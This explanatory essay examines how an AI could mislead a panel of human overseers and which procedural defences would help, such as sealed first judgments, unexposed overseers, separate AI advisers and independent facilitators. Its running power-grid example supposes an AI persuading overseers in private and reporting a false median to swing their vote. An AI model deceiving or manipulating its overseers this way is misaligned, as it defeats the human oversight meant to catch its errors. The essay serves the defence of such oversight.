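When an AI misleads a whole panel, it makes its case to the overseers, each overseer revises a judgment, a facilitator shares the results, and the panel votes. Four changes to the usual procedures would each interrupt this sequence at a different point. Overseers could record a judgment before they hear from the AI, some could have no contact with it, each could consult a different AI, or they could compare what the AI told them. In 1975 Dalkey wrote that nobody had studied how well anonymity, or choosing experts at random, reduces the dependence between experts' estimates. The evidence on these four changes is also thin, and most of it comes from experiments that had another purpose.

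### Recording a judgment before any contact with the AI

A sealed first judgment is an answer that an overseer records before hearing from the AI or the other panel members. It preserves what the panel thought beforehand, though it doesn't stop the AI from persuading anyone. In the power grid case, the sealed record would show one vote to approve, and there were four after the private conversations. A reviewer could see that three overseers had changed sides, all in the AI's favour, and ask each of them why. A sound argument would produce the same shift, so the shift is only a reason to check the AI's claims.

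Writing an answer down might also make people harder to mislead, but the evidence for this is weak. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people make 50 predictions each, such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. They recorded an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. People who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice from a single AI kept their answer 49 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the task. When three AIs all gave the wrong answer, people kept the right one only 21 to 42 percent of the time.

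The judgment also has to come before any contact with the AI, even something that seems harmless, such as a briefing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans who discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay strictly neutral and help them examine their own reasoning. Their opinions changed after that conversation, before they met their group. People who had instead reflected alone in writing or watched an unrelated video changed their opinions after the group discussion.

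Someone has to tell the overseers what they are judging. If the AI drafts that description, it still influences them before they form their own judgments. A staff member with no stake in the outcome could instead assemble the fault log, the outage history and the text of the proposed change, leaving out the AI's reasons.

The panel must also decide how to use the sealed answers. Counting only those would ignore anything true the AI said, but if only the final votes count, the sealed answers serve only as a record. As a compromise, the panel could let overseers change their votes if they name the claim that persuaded them, and delay the decision until someone has checked those claims. The three overseers who switched would probably have named the AI's count of faults caused by inspectors, which is the claim that needed checking.

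### Keeping some overseers away from the AI

An unexposed overseer judges the case without hearing the AI's argument, so the argument can't mislead them. This is the most direct of the four changes.

In the earlier example, a misleading argument raises each overseer's chance of error from 20 to 60 percent, and when all five panel members hear it, the majority is wrong 68 percent of the time. If only two of the five hear it, the majority is wrong 23 percent of the time, because even if the AI misleads both of them, at least one of the three who didn't hear the argument must also make a mistake.

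Unexposed overseers also miss the AI's good arguments. Suppose, as before, that nine arguments in ten are sound and cut a listener's error rate to 10 percent, while the tenth is misleading. The table shows how often the majority of a panel of five would be wrong.

| Unexposed members | After a sound argument | After a misleading argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 68% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 54% | 6.7% |
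| 2 | 2.0% | 38% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 23% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 12% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

With three or four members who don't hear the AI, the panel does better than it would if everyone heard it or if no one did. The panel gets some of the benefit of the AI's sound arguments, and the misleading ones reach fewer members. The exact figures depend on invented error rates, but a mixed panel would still be attractive if those rates were somewhat off.

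It depends on the unexposed members being as reliable on the misleading cases as on the others. If an AI goes wrong because the case itself is deceptive, people who never spoke to the AI may go wrong too.

### What happens when people and AI judge apart

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It compares the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises a person who then decides, with a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

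Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using 10 existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. They worked out what every possible pair of unaided people would have decided together with the AI. Four of the datasets concerned medical diagnosis, such as spotting skin cancer. The rest covered online reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

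The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. Having the AI explain its advice seldom closed the gap. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about the same in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 percent of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

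For oversight, the results when the AI was wrong matter more than the average. In those cases, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working without AI. The next table shows how the two arrangements resolved disagreements between a person and the AI.

| When a person and the AI disagreed | The advised person ended up right | The unaided tiebreaker was right |
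|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly stuck to their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. The tiebreakers received no advice, yet when the AI was wrong, they chose its answer 53 percent of the time. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the tiebreakers would have been right equally often in both rows. The difference between 71 and 47 percent suggests that people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

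This weakens the calculation for the power grid. If the three unexposed overseers also erred 53 percent of the time on the misleading proposals, the majority would be wrong in 61 percent of those cases instead of 23 percent, barely better than the 68 percent for a panel in which everyone heard the AI.

Which figure is nearer the truth depends on the source of the mistake. If the fault log lists every fault found on an inspection day but not who caused it, an overseer who reads only the log may blame the inspectors, as the AI did. If the log is clear and only the AI's account of it is misleading, an unexposed overseer has a good chance of getting it right. Unexposed members therefore protect better against a misleading argument than against misleading evidence.

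The tree has a second weakness, unrelated to shared errors. It works like a majority vote of two people and an AI, with the second person voting only if needed. An AI that proposes a change will presumably vote for it, so a bad proposal would pass if either person approved it. If each person independently errs one time in five, 36 percent of bad proposals would pass, compared with 20 percent for one overseer deciding alone. A panel that copies the tree should keep the separate judgments but remove the AI's vote.

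The average also treats all mistakes as equally serious. The AIs in these datasets were right 77 percent of the time, so the tree gained more from accepting correct answers than it lost from accepting wrong ones. By the researchers' figures, though, AI advice would be better if accepting a wrong AI answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A blackout can do far more than three times the harm of an unnecessary inspection, which takes up a crew's time.

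The AIs in these studies gave a prediction, sometimes with a short explanation. They didn't answer objections or talk to anyone for 15 minutes, so the finding that 80 percent of people held on to a correct answer may overstate how well overseers would do in conversation with an AI. None of the people whose answers served as tiebreakers knew they were breaking a tie, and someone who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed might look at the case more carefully.

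Berger and colleagues also found that the result depended on who the second person was. Low performers were 17 points more accurate with a high performer as tiebreaker than with AI advice, but slightly less accurate with a low performer as tiebreaker. A panel that can keep only one or two members away from the AI should probably choose its best judges, even though they would also be the best at questioning the AI.

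### Who counts as unexposed?

An overseer who skips the AI's argument about the inspections may still have learned the job from the same AI. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this kind of influence, in which 576 medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first experiment, the novices had AI help during training, diagnosis, both or neither.

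Novices who trained with the AI later made more accurate diagnoses, even without its help. But AI help during training led to more shared errors than AI help during diagnosis. The novices had apparently learned the same way of reading a scan, along with its blind spots. He et al. point out that this limits the benefit of pooling their judgments.

In the second experiment, however, novices who had AI help with an earlier set of diagnoses did better on later ones without it, and made fewer errors in common. So past contact with an AI doesn't always lead people to make the same errors, and the stage at which they use it seems to matter. These were beginners using an AI that gave predictions without arguments, so the results may not carry over to experienced engineers. They are still a reason to ask how an overseer learned to read a fault log before calling that person unexposed.

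The EU's AI Act contains a rule that resembles this kind of separation. An organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

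The two people must check the match separately, but both start from the AI's proposed match, so its choice can influence both of them. A stricter version would give one of them the camera image and several possible faces, without revealing which face the AI had picked.

### A different AI for each overseer

The power grid example shows the most that separate AI advisers could achieve. Suppose again that an AI's arguments are misleading one time in ten and otherwise make no difference. If all five overseers shared one AI, the panel would be wrong on 12.0 percent of proposals. If each had a separate AI and the five AIs went wrong independently, that would fall to 9.3 percent, still worse than the 5.8 percent with no AI. The real gain would be smaller, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

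Tsuchiya and Baba tested a related idea, giving each person advice from several AIs. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70 percent of cases but not on the same ones, and a language model put their reasoning into words. Three advisers helped more than one did on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. Five advisers were no better than one on any task.

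The more useful result for oversight is that people kept a correct first answer much more often when one adviser dissented. When three machine advisers were unanimous and wrong, people kept a correct first answer 21 to 42 percent of the time. When one of the three disagreed with the other two, they kept it 60 to 75 percent of the time.

Unanimous advisers swayed people whether or not the advisers deserved to be trusted. On the income task, people who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90 percent of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46 percent when they were split. Overall, people who began by disagreeing with the advisers ended up right about half the time in both situations. Disagreement among the advisers also lowered people's confidence, and when five advisers split three to two, hearing them didn't improve accuracy.

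An organisation could still benefit from this, because it may care more about preserving correct objections than about average accuracy. It could give every overseer a second AI to look for faults in the first AI's proposal. This critic would have to be allowed to report no faults, because overseers will learn to ignore it if it objects to every proposal.

### Comparing what the AI told each overseer

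Comparing conversations makes it harder for the AI to tell different people different things. In theory, this removes the whole advantage a persuader gains from private messages. No known experiment has tested it on an oversight panel, or on any other panel whose members each spoke privately with the same AI.

The nearest evidence concerns the exchange of facts. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and revised their answers after feedback. Telling people where their own answer ranked in the group worked no better than giving them the usual median and quartiles. Adding one relevant fact to the median and quartiles improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin and led people to change more of their answers. A comparison that reveals when the grid's trial took place could help in the same way. The result also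 means that whoever chooses which fact to circulate has a good deal of influence.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that talking with an AI can prepare people to talk to one another. Groups whose members had first spoken to the neutral chatbot had better discussions, with fuller reasons and more respect for counterarguments, and the benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. The effect was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The same language model served as the chatbot and scored the discussions, though the researchers checked its scores against another model and against human ratings. The study could not test whether the groups reached more accurate conclusions, because the policy questions had no correct answers to check against.

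However, comparison can undo the change that keeps some overseers unexposed to the AI's case. An unexposed overseer who listens to colleagues read out the AI's best points has heard that case, perhaps in a more persuasive form because it comes from people they trust. Unexposed members should therefore vote before the comparison begins, and the panel should keep those votes separate from any later ones.

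### When the summary is false

All four changes rely on the facilitator. In a Delphi procedure, members learn about one another only through the summary. Several researchers have tested what happens when that summary is false.

Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran a Delphi study about the aims of the University of Virginia's school of education. Participants gave one item a low rating, but the researchers told them that the group had rated it highly. In later rounds the participants rated it above average. Cyphert and Gant took this as evidence that Delphi can shape opinion as well as collect it.

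The false chart that Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer gave their 21 participants had a weaker effect, most of which disappeared. They had picked a goal on which the group already agreed fairly well, expecting the false result to surprise people. The researchers think the ratings recovered because the next chart was genuine and people saw that the group was closer to their original view than they had supposed. A dishonest facilitator wouldn't have given them a genuine chart.

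*The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements* covers deception that continues. Two groups of thirty US Air Force officers each answered thirty factual statements, with false statistics on half of them, and another group answered questions about values. The false statistics were highly successful in moving answers towards the researcher's target, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. The officers who saw false figures also became less confident overall, so a panel that loses confidence as it converges may deserve further scrutiny.

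Choosing strong-minded overseers may not help. In a study reported in the 1975 Delphi handbook, Norman Mulgrave and Alex Ducanis gave 98 graduate students a test of dogmatism and found that the most dogmatic changed their answers more than the least dogmatic, though they had expected the opposite. Among students whose answers lay outside the middle half of the group's, 65 to 76 percent of the most dogmatic changed in the second round, depending on the type of question, compared with 51 to 63 percent of the least dogmatic. Mulgrave and Ducanis suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that the group's median served as one.

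On the power grid, false summaries could replace the AI's argument. Suppose the five overseers never speak to the AI, which only collects their estimates of 60, 80, 104, 130 and 170 hours. It falsely reports a median of 52, and each overseer moves halfway towards that figure. The estimates become 56, 66, 78, 91 and 111, two of which are below the 75-hour line for approval. The AI reports 52 again, and everyone again moves halfway. The estimates become 54, 59, 65, 71.5 and 81.5, and four overseers approve. The vote is four to one, as before, although the overseers have heard no argument.

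The overseers could easily expose the fraud if they saw one another's figures, because none of them wrote a number as low as 52. But a procedure that keeps members apart to protect their judgment also prevents them from checking what the facilitator tells them about the others.

### When an AI runs the panel

Facilitating a Delphi is slow and tedious, so people are already handing parts of it to AI. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) goes furthest. It uses language models with different expert personas as all the panelists, and another model as the mediator, summarising their estimates and arguments between rounds. This makes a three-round study that would take people three or four months fast and cheap.

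The estimates were accurate where Lorenz and Fritz could check them. Panels of five personas running on the best models predicted an AI system's scores on computer hacking tests with errors of about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems' scores. But those panels answered only once, with no summary or revision, so their accuracy is no evidence that the AI mediator's summaries were fair or useful.

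Every step of an AI-run panel is recorded and repeatable, which is an advantage for an auditor. In one of their studies, Lorenz and Fritz traced a gap between human and AI estimates to an ambiguous question, reworded it, and ran the panel again. An auditor could likewise remove a suspect claim from the evidence, or swap in another mediator, and see whether the answer changed. An auditor can't do this with human overseers, because they can't forget what they have heard.

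Agreement among AI panelists is poor evidence of what people would conclude. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents end in agreement too often. Minority views may be the ones that matter most on an oversight panel, and the paper warns that using AI agents in place of people risks leaving those views out.

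In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) keep people in charge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises published evidence from a restricted set of sources, a human facilitator checks the summaries, and a panel of six senior experts gives ratings and reasons. When the researchers gave the AI the questions from six earlier expert panels and guidelines, it reached the same conclusion on 95 percent of items. It was weaker on practical experience, and it disagreed with the experts on some questions about strength training because the answer depended on circumstances.

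This design is more cautious, but it still gives every expert the same AI-written evidence. It also depends heavily on one facilitator, who chose the sources, prompted the AI, classified the experts' reasons, and could reclassify a disagreement as "conditional consensus" if the views seemed reconcilable. Speed and Metwally acknowledge that facilitators' framing affects how a panel sees its own members' opinions. Their trials of the full method used only one round, so they didn't test how reading an AI-assisted summary affects a panel's next vote.

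An AI that writes summaries can mislead with words as well as numbers. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them. For most of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. For some participants, Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns. Those participants changed their attitudes more, especially if they had chatted with Yuu beforehand, and their acceptance rose at the moment Yuu was persuaded. When Yuu remained unconvinced, people changed their attitudes less.

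Participants knew the chatbot they were following as a "dialogue agent". A summary saying that "one member who had doubts about the fault figures is now satisfied" might well influence overseers more, because they would take that member for a colleague. Each overseer would know only that he or she hadn't written it. Even a true summary could mislead if the AI reported the one member who had been persuaded and left out the two who hadn't.

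If the persuader also writes the summaries, keeping the overseers apart protects it from discovery. The simplest remedy is to give that job to a person or program that had no part in preparing the proposal. A different AI would be better than the same one, but it might still repeat a misleading claim without detecting it.

Other safeguards would make the facilitator's honesty easier to check. With only five overseers there is little need for a median, so the facilitator can circulate all five figures and each member can confirm that their own is included. Reasons can go out in the members' own words, or in a paraphrase that the writer has approved. In a group this small, colleagues may recognise one another's style, which reduces anonymity somewhat. Someone outside the panel can keep the original answers and compare them with the summaries, preferably before the vote takes effect.

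## Do the results carry over to moral questions?

Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from questions whose answers someone can look up or wait for. Overseers will also face questions that no record can settle. Suppose the AI proposes to stop inspections only on the lines that serve a remote valley and to spend the money in the city, where it will prevent more hours of outages. All five overseers accept the figures but disagree about whether it is fair to make a few hundred households bear the extra outages. Four of the five come to agree with the AI after it tells each overseer in private that an hour without power is equally bad wherever it happens, so the plan with the fewest hours is the right one.

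Overseers can check the figures against next year's outages, but no later event will show whether the valley's households had a moral claim that the AI overlooked in its argument.

### Dalkey's tests for value judgments

Dalkey took up this problem in 1969. Organisations were already using Delphi to set objectives, although RAND had tested it only on factual questions. Panelists might, for instance, be asked to divide 100 points among a firm's goals. The prevailing opinion was that value judgments cannot be true or accurate in any clear sense. Dalkey doubted that executives who had drawn up a list of objectives would accept that any other list was just as good, since they seem to presume that theirs is in some sense correct.

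He proposed to adopt that presumption and see what followed. If a panel is estimating a correct answer, the arithmetic of averaging applies to values as it does to facts. The presumption also has consequences that researchers can test:

1. **Judgments are not capricious.** Each person's answer should be fairly stable. Asking twice proves little, because people remember what they said, so Dalkey suggested looking at the spread of the group's answers. A flat or U-shaped distribution would count against the presumption.
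2. **Answers converge with feedback.** Panelists who are all estimating the same thing should learn something from one another's answers.
3. **Similar panels agree.** Two panels of similar people should reach similar judgments and move in the same direction between rounds.

Dalkey expected some judgments to fail, but he thought that if most did, there would be little substance to them. He also warned in a footnote that people seem to converge very little after feedback when they state personal values, which amounts to reporting how they feel. Overseers' answers to the valley question may or may not converge, depending on whether they take it as a question about what the grid company owes its customers or about their own feelings.

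The follow-up experiment favoured his proposal. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, asked two groups of students to list and rate the things that matter in higher education and for the quality of life. The ratings mostly formed a single, roughly bell-shaped peak, different groups' ratings correlated highly, and answers converged about as much as answers to factual questions do. This last comparison is loose, because results on factual questions vary so much that it is hard to choose a fair set for comparison.

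*Group Judgment Technology*, a CCBS proposal for a research project led by Dalkey, mentions another encouraging result. When people rated possible careers against personal objectives, the group's ratings of those objectives predicted an individual's choice more reliably than individual ratings did. Averaging may therefore remove noise from statements of value too. But predicting people's choices is different from knowing what they ought to choose. Also, according to the proposal, nobody had carefully tested which questions the procedure suits.

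### Groups that discuss moral questions

The students had rated broad aims that few people oppose. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) instead asked 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at one in Vancouver to rate the acceptability of controversial acts from 0 to 10. In one story, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family.

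Depending on the story, 34 to 56 percent of people answered 0 or 10. When such answers are split between the two ends, the distribution is closer to a U than a bell, and the answers would count as capricious under Dalkey's test. But people who gave extreme ratings were typically more confident than those who gave ratings in the middle. Firm convictions on both sides can produce a U shape, so the shape is poor evidence of caprice.

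The participants then formed groups of three and had two minutes per story to try to agree on a rating. Groups agreed more often when the member with the middle rating was confident and the members at the extremes were not. The middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with middle ratings "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

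In Buenos Aires, people also gave private ratings after the discussion. The group's average had become more extreme in 41 percent of debates and more moderate in 42.5 percent, so discussion had no general tendency in either direction. The result depended largely on who was in the group. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their mean is 6.3, but the middle member is at 9 and will probably pull any agreement towards 9. An AI might therefore steer a panel by making one well-placed member more confident, without changing anyone's rating, though nobody appears to have tested this.

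A group's verdict can also differ from what its members privately think. Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami compared group and individual judgments of moral dilemmas, and Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reprints their main findings. Groups that reached a consensus gave more utilitarian verdicts than individuals did; they were more willing to accept harm to some people for a greater overall benefit. The members' own judgments did not change, so they had agreed to a verdict they did not necessarily hold. They also felt less stress than people who judged alone.

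*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* uses a statistical model to examine why groups judge moral dilemmas differently from individuals. Analyses of this kind suggest that groups give more weight to consequences but respect moral norms about as much as individuals do. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that groups of AI models also become more utilitarian through discussion, so replacing some overseers with AI panelists would not remove this tendency.

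The AI's case for the valley plan is utilitarian. A panel that has to agree on a joint answer may favour the plan for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. A private vote after the meeting would reveal any gap between the joint answer and the members' own views. It is hard to say whether the joint answer or the members' own views would be better. The lower stress of deciding together may help people think clearly, or the shared responsibility may make a harmful choice too easy.

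### Moral advice from an AI

The early experiments used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They showed people one of these answers before asking for a verdict, and most sided with the advice they had seen.

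Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. They can't all have been right, because the judgments they thought they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. Overseers may likewise be unable to reconstruct their first judgment on a moral question, which is a strong reason to have them seal it at the start.

The same researchers then tested whether the argument or the recommendation alone had changed people's minds. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), they removed the reasons from some answers and attributed some answers to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger.

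| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Neither the reasons nor the named source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant and that any advice offers a way out of them. If so, an overseer who sincerely cites the AI's argument may have followed its recommendation rather than the argument.

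A newer experiment points the other way. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people judge dilemmas after a robotic voice, which they took for an AI, gave scripted answers that went against common moral norms. People conformed more when the voice added a sentence or two of justification, to a degree comparable with the effect of a unanimous human group. The measure is hard to interpret because Venerina and colleagues count closeness to a "predicted" answer as conformity, but say they derived the predictions from people who had not been influenced.

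People in both experiments heard the advice before committing to a judgment, whereas overseers with sealed judgments would commit first. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people in Japan first gave a verdict, and then an argument against it, written by ChatGPT, was read aloud. Thirty-seven percent reversed their verdict on the bridge dilemma, and 32 percent did so on a milder version in which a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without an argument, so some of the reversals may have come from reconsidering alone.

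Tamura and colleagues always argued against the participant, so people moved in both directions. An AI with a goal would argue the same side to everyone. In the study, 27 percent of participants initially approved of pushing the stranger. If 37 percent of the opponents changed sides and no supporters did, approval would rise to 54 percent. If the AI argued the opposite case equally well, approval would fall to 17 percent.

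Trust in AI did not predict who changed their minds in this study, although it did when an AI argued about conspiracy theories. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found no link with trust, but people who were more afraid of being wrong more readily followed advice from both AI and experts. Choosing overseers who distrust AI may therefore help less on moral questions than on factual ones.

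### How persuasion can pass Dalkey's tests

An AI can make a panel's moral judgments converge without bringing them closer to a correct answer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale and discussed some of the acts with a chatbot. The participants did not know that the chatbot argued for leniency when their rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below.

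High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes remained two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out as the explanation. A Delphi facilitator who saw only the numbers would see a panel converging, as Dalkey's presumption predicts. Asking the participants would have done little to reveal the chatbot's influence, because they rated it no more convincing than a neutral one.

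Agreement between separate panels is no more reliable as evidence. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again.

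People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more inclined to follow rules, and those who had talked to the consequence-based one became more inclined to weigh consequences. Both changes were still clear two weeks later, although the shift towards rules had faded somewhat.

Two panels that used the same chatbot would therefore tend to move the same way, as Dalkey's test of similar panels requires, while panels that used different chatbots would tend to move apart whenever a rule conflicts with the best outcome. Each pair of panels that shared a chatbot could seem to be converging on a correct answer, but the two pairs' answers would be opposed. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments and were not just being agreeable. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the arguments were sound, since the effects of both chatbots lasted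 even though they moved people in opposite directions.

The influence can also spread to subjects the AI never mentioned. In a second experiment, 274 people judged the dilemmas, some with a chatbot's help and some alone, and then rated eleven public policies, such as compulsory vaccination. According to the researchers' analysis, the rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, which lowered their support for ten of the eleven policies. The other chatbot had no consistent effect on policy views. An AI that discusses fairness with overseers in routine cases could affect how they later judge the valley plan.

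### A sound argument should also move everyone

Overseers who change their minds together have not necessarily made a mistake. A sound moral argument gives all of them a reason to change, and a panel that split at random after hearing it would be doing badly. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) propose a model to explain why public opinion changes especially fast on issues such as gay rights. It predicts that positions with better support from arguments about harm and fairness will gain ground among liberals and conservatives alike. If those arguments are good, the shared movement is moral progress, and it would be wrong to treat it as correlated error.

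The AI's arguments may also be good. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) revisits a major evaluation of AI moral reasoning and argues that recent papers have overstated the models' failures. Overseers who reject an argument because an AI made it could be discarding the best advice they have.

On factual questions, researchers can tell shared insight from shared error because they know the answers and can measure how correlated people's errors are. On moral questions, they can measure only how much people's answers agree, and both shared insight and shared error increase agreement. They therefore can't use the formula for the effective number of judgments, which requires the error correlation.

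We need to know how much more often an AI persuades people when it is right than when it is wrong, and we can't learn that from the panel's vote alone. Suppose the valley plan is as likely to be fair as unfair, and the AI would convince a panel 80 percent of the time if the plan were fair and 70 percent of the time if it were unfair. If the panel is convinced, the chance that the plan is fair rises only from 50 to 53 percent. If the AI would convince the panel of an unfair plan only 20 percent of the time, the same vote raises the chance to 80 percent.

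An organisation could get a rough idea by having the AI argue the opposite case to similar people who have not heard the first. If it succeeds equally well on both sides, its success is weak evidence of which side is right. If it succeeds on only one side, that side may have the better argument, but people may also have leaned that way already, or the AI's training may have made it a weaker advocate for the other side.

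### Mapping the disagreement

The ethical Delphi keeps Delphi's anonymous rounds but uses them to set out moral arguments and show where people agree and disagree, rather than to average their judgments. Its aim is much like that of Turoff's policy Delphi. Kate Millar, Ben Mepham and colleagues developed it in the mid-2000s for debates about biotechnology in farming and food.

For the valley plan, the resulting report might record that three overseers count every hour of outage equally, one believes every household is entitled to a minimum standard of service, and one thinks nobody should decide before asking the valley's residents. An average acceptability rating of 6 out of 10 would hide these differences, but from the report the manager who has to decide could see that a guaranteed minimum for the valley might satisfy one objector and a public meeting the other.

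Someone still has to make the decision, and the map covers only the positions that panelists hold or think to mention. If the AI has already talked the whole panel out of believing in a minimum standard, that position may never appear. The facilitator should therefore collect arguments before the overseers hear from the AI and again afterwards, then ask the overseers why they dropped any that are missing from the second set.

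### Finding out what the agreement rests on

A vote reveals little about an overseer's reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and offered them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. People most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against, picking it 40 percent of the time. The study measured which adviser people would consult, not whether it persuaded them, but it suggests that overseers may welcome an AI that starts from their values and leads them to an unexpected conclusion, as an honest moral argument often does.

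The facilitator can ask each overseer which reason changed their mind, and whether they would vote differently if that reason turned out to be bad. Someone who would approve the plan anyway has not yet named the real reason. The organisation could also copy Krügel and colleagues' design by giving a few similar people the AI's recommendation without its argument. If their views shift as much as those of the overseers who heard the full case, the argument probably didn't cause the shift.

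Once the panel has a list of reasons, it can look for flaws in them. Some will rest on facts, such as how many households in the valley depend on medical equipment at home, and the panel can check those with the ordinary procedures for factual questions. Others are principles, which the panel can test by applying them to other cases. If an hour without power is equally bad everywhere, the company should also be willing to neglect the line to a hospital whenever the money would prevent more hours of outage elsewhere. An overseer who rejects that conclusion has to revise the principle, and the revised version may no longer support the valley plan.

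The value of this test depends on who the critics are. Five city residents may not think of everything a long winter outage does to a farm, so someone from the valley should take part. The AI may also answer every objection fluently, so the overseers should have time to examine its replies without the AI.

The panel can also test whether a reason persuades people who have never spoken to the AI. An overseer who has changed sides explains the reason in his or her own words to a colleague who hasn't spoken to the AI, and another person presents the best case against it. The test has to remove the AI's wording, the length of its explanations and its ability to answer each doubt immediately. Hiding the AI's involvement isn't enough, because Krügel and colleagues found that the named source of the advice made little difference. The colleague should record a judgment beforehand and should not learn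 how many others have agreed.

No known experiment has tried this with moral arguments, and the result could mislead, because a catchy but bad argument may survive retelling and a good but complicated one may not. Still, if the unexposed colleague accepts the reason after hearing both sides, the panel can be more confident that its appeal doesn't depend on the AI's skill as a speaker. If only people who have talked to the AI accept the reason, the panel should find out why before it approves the plan.
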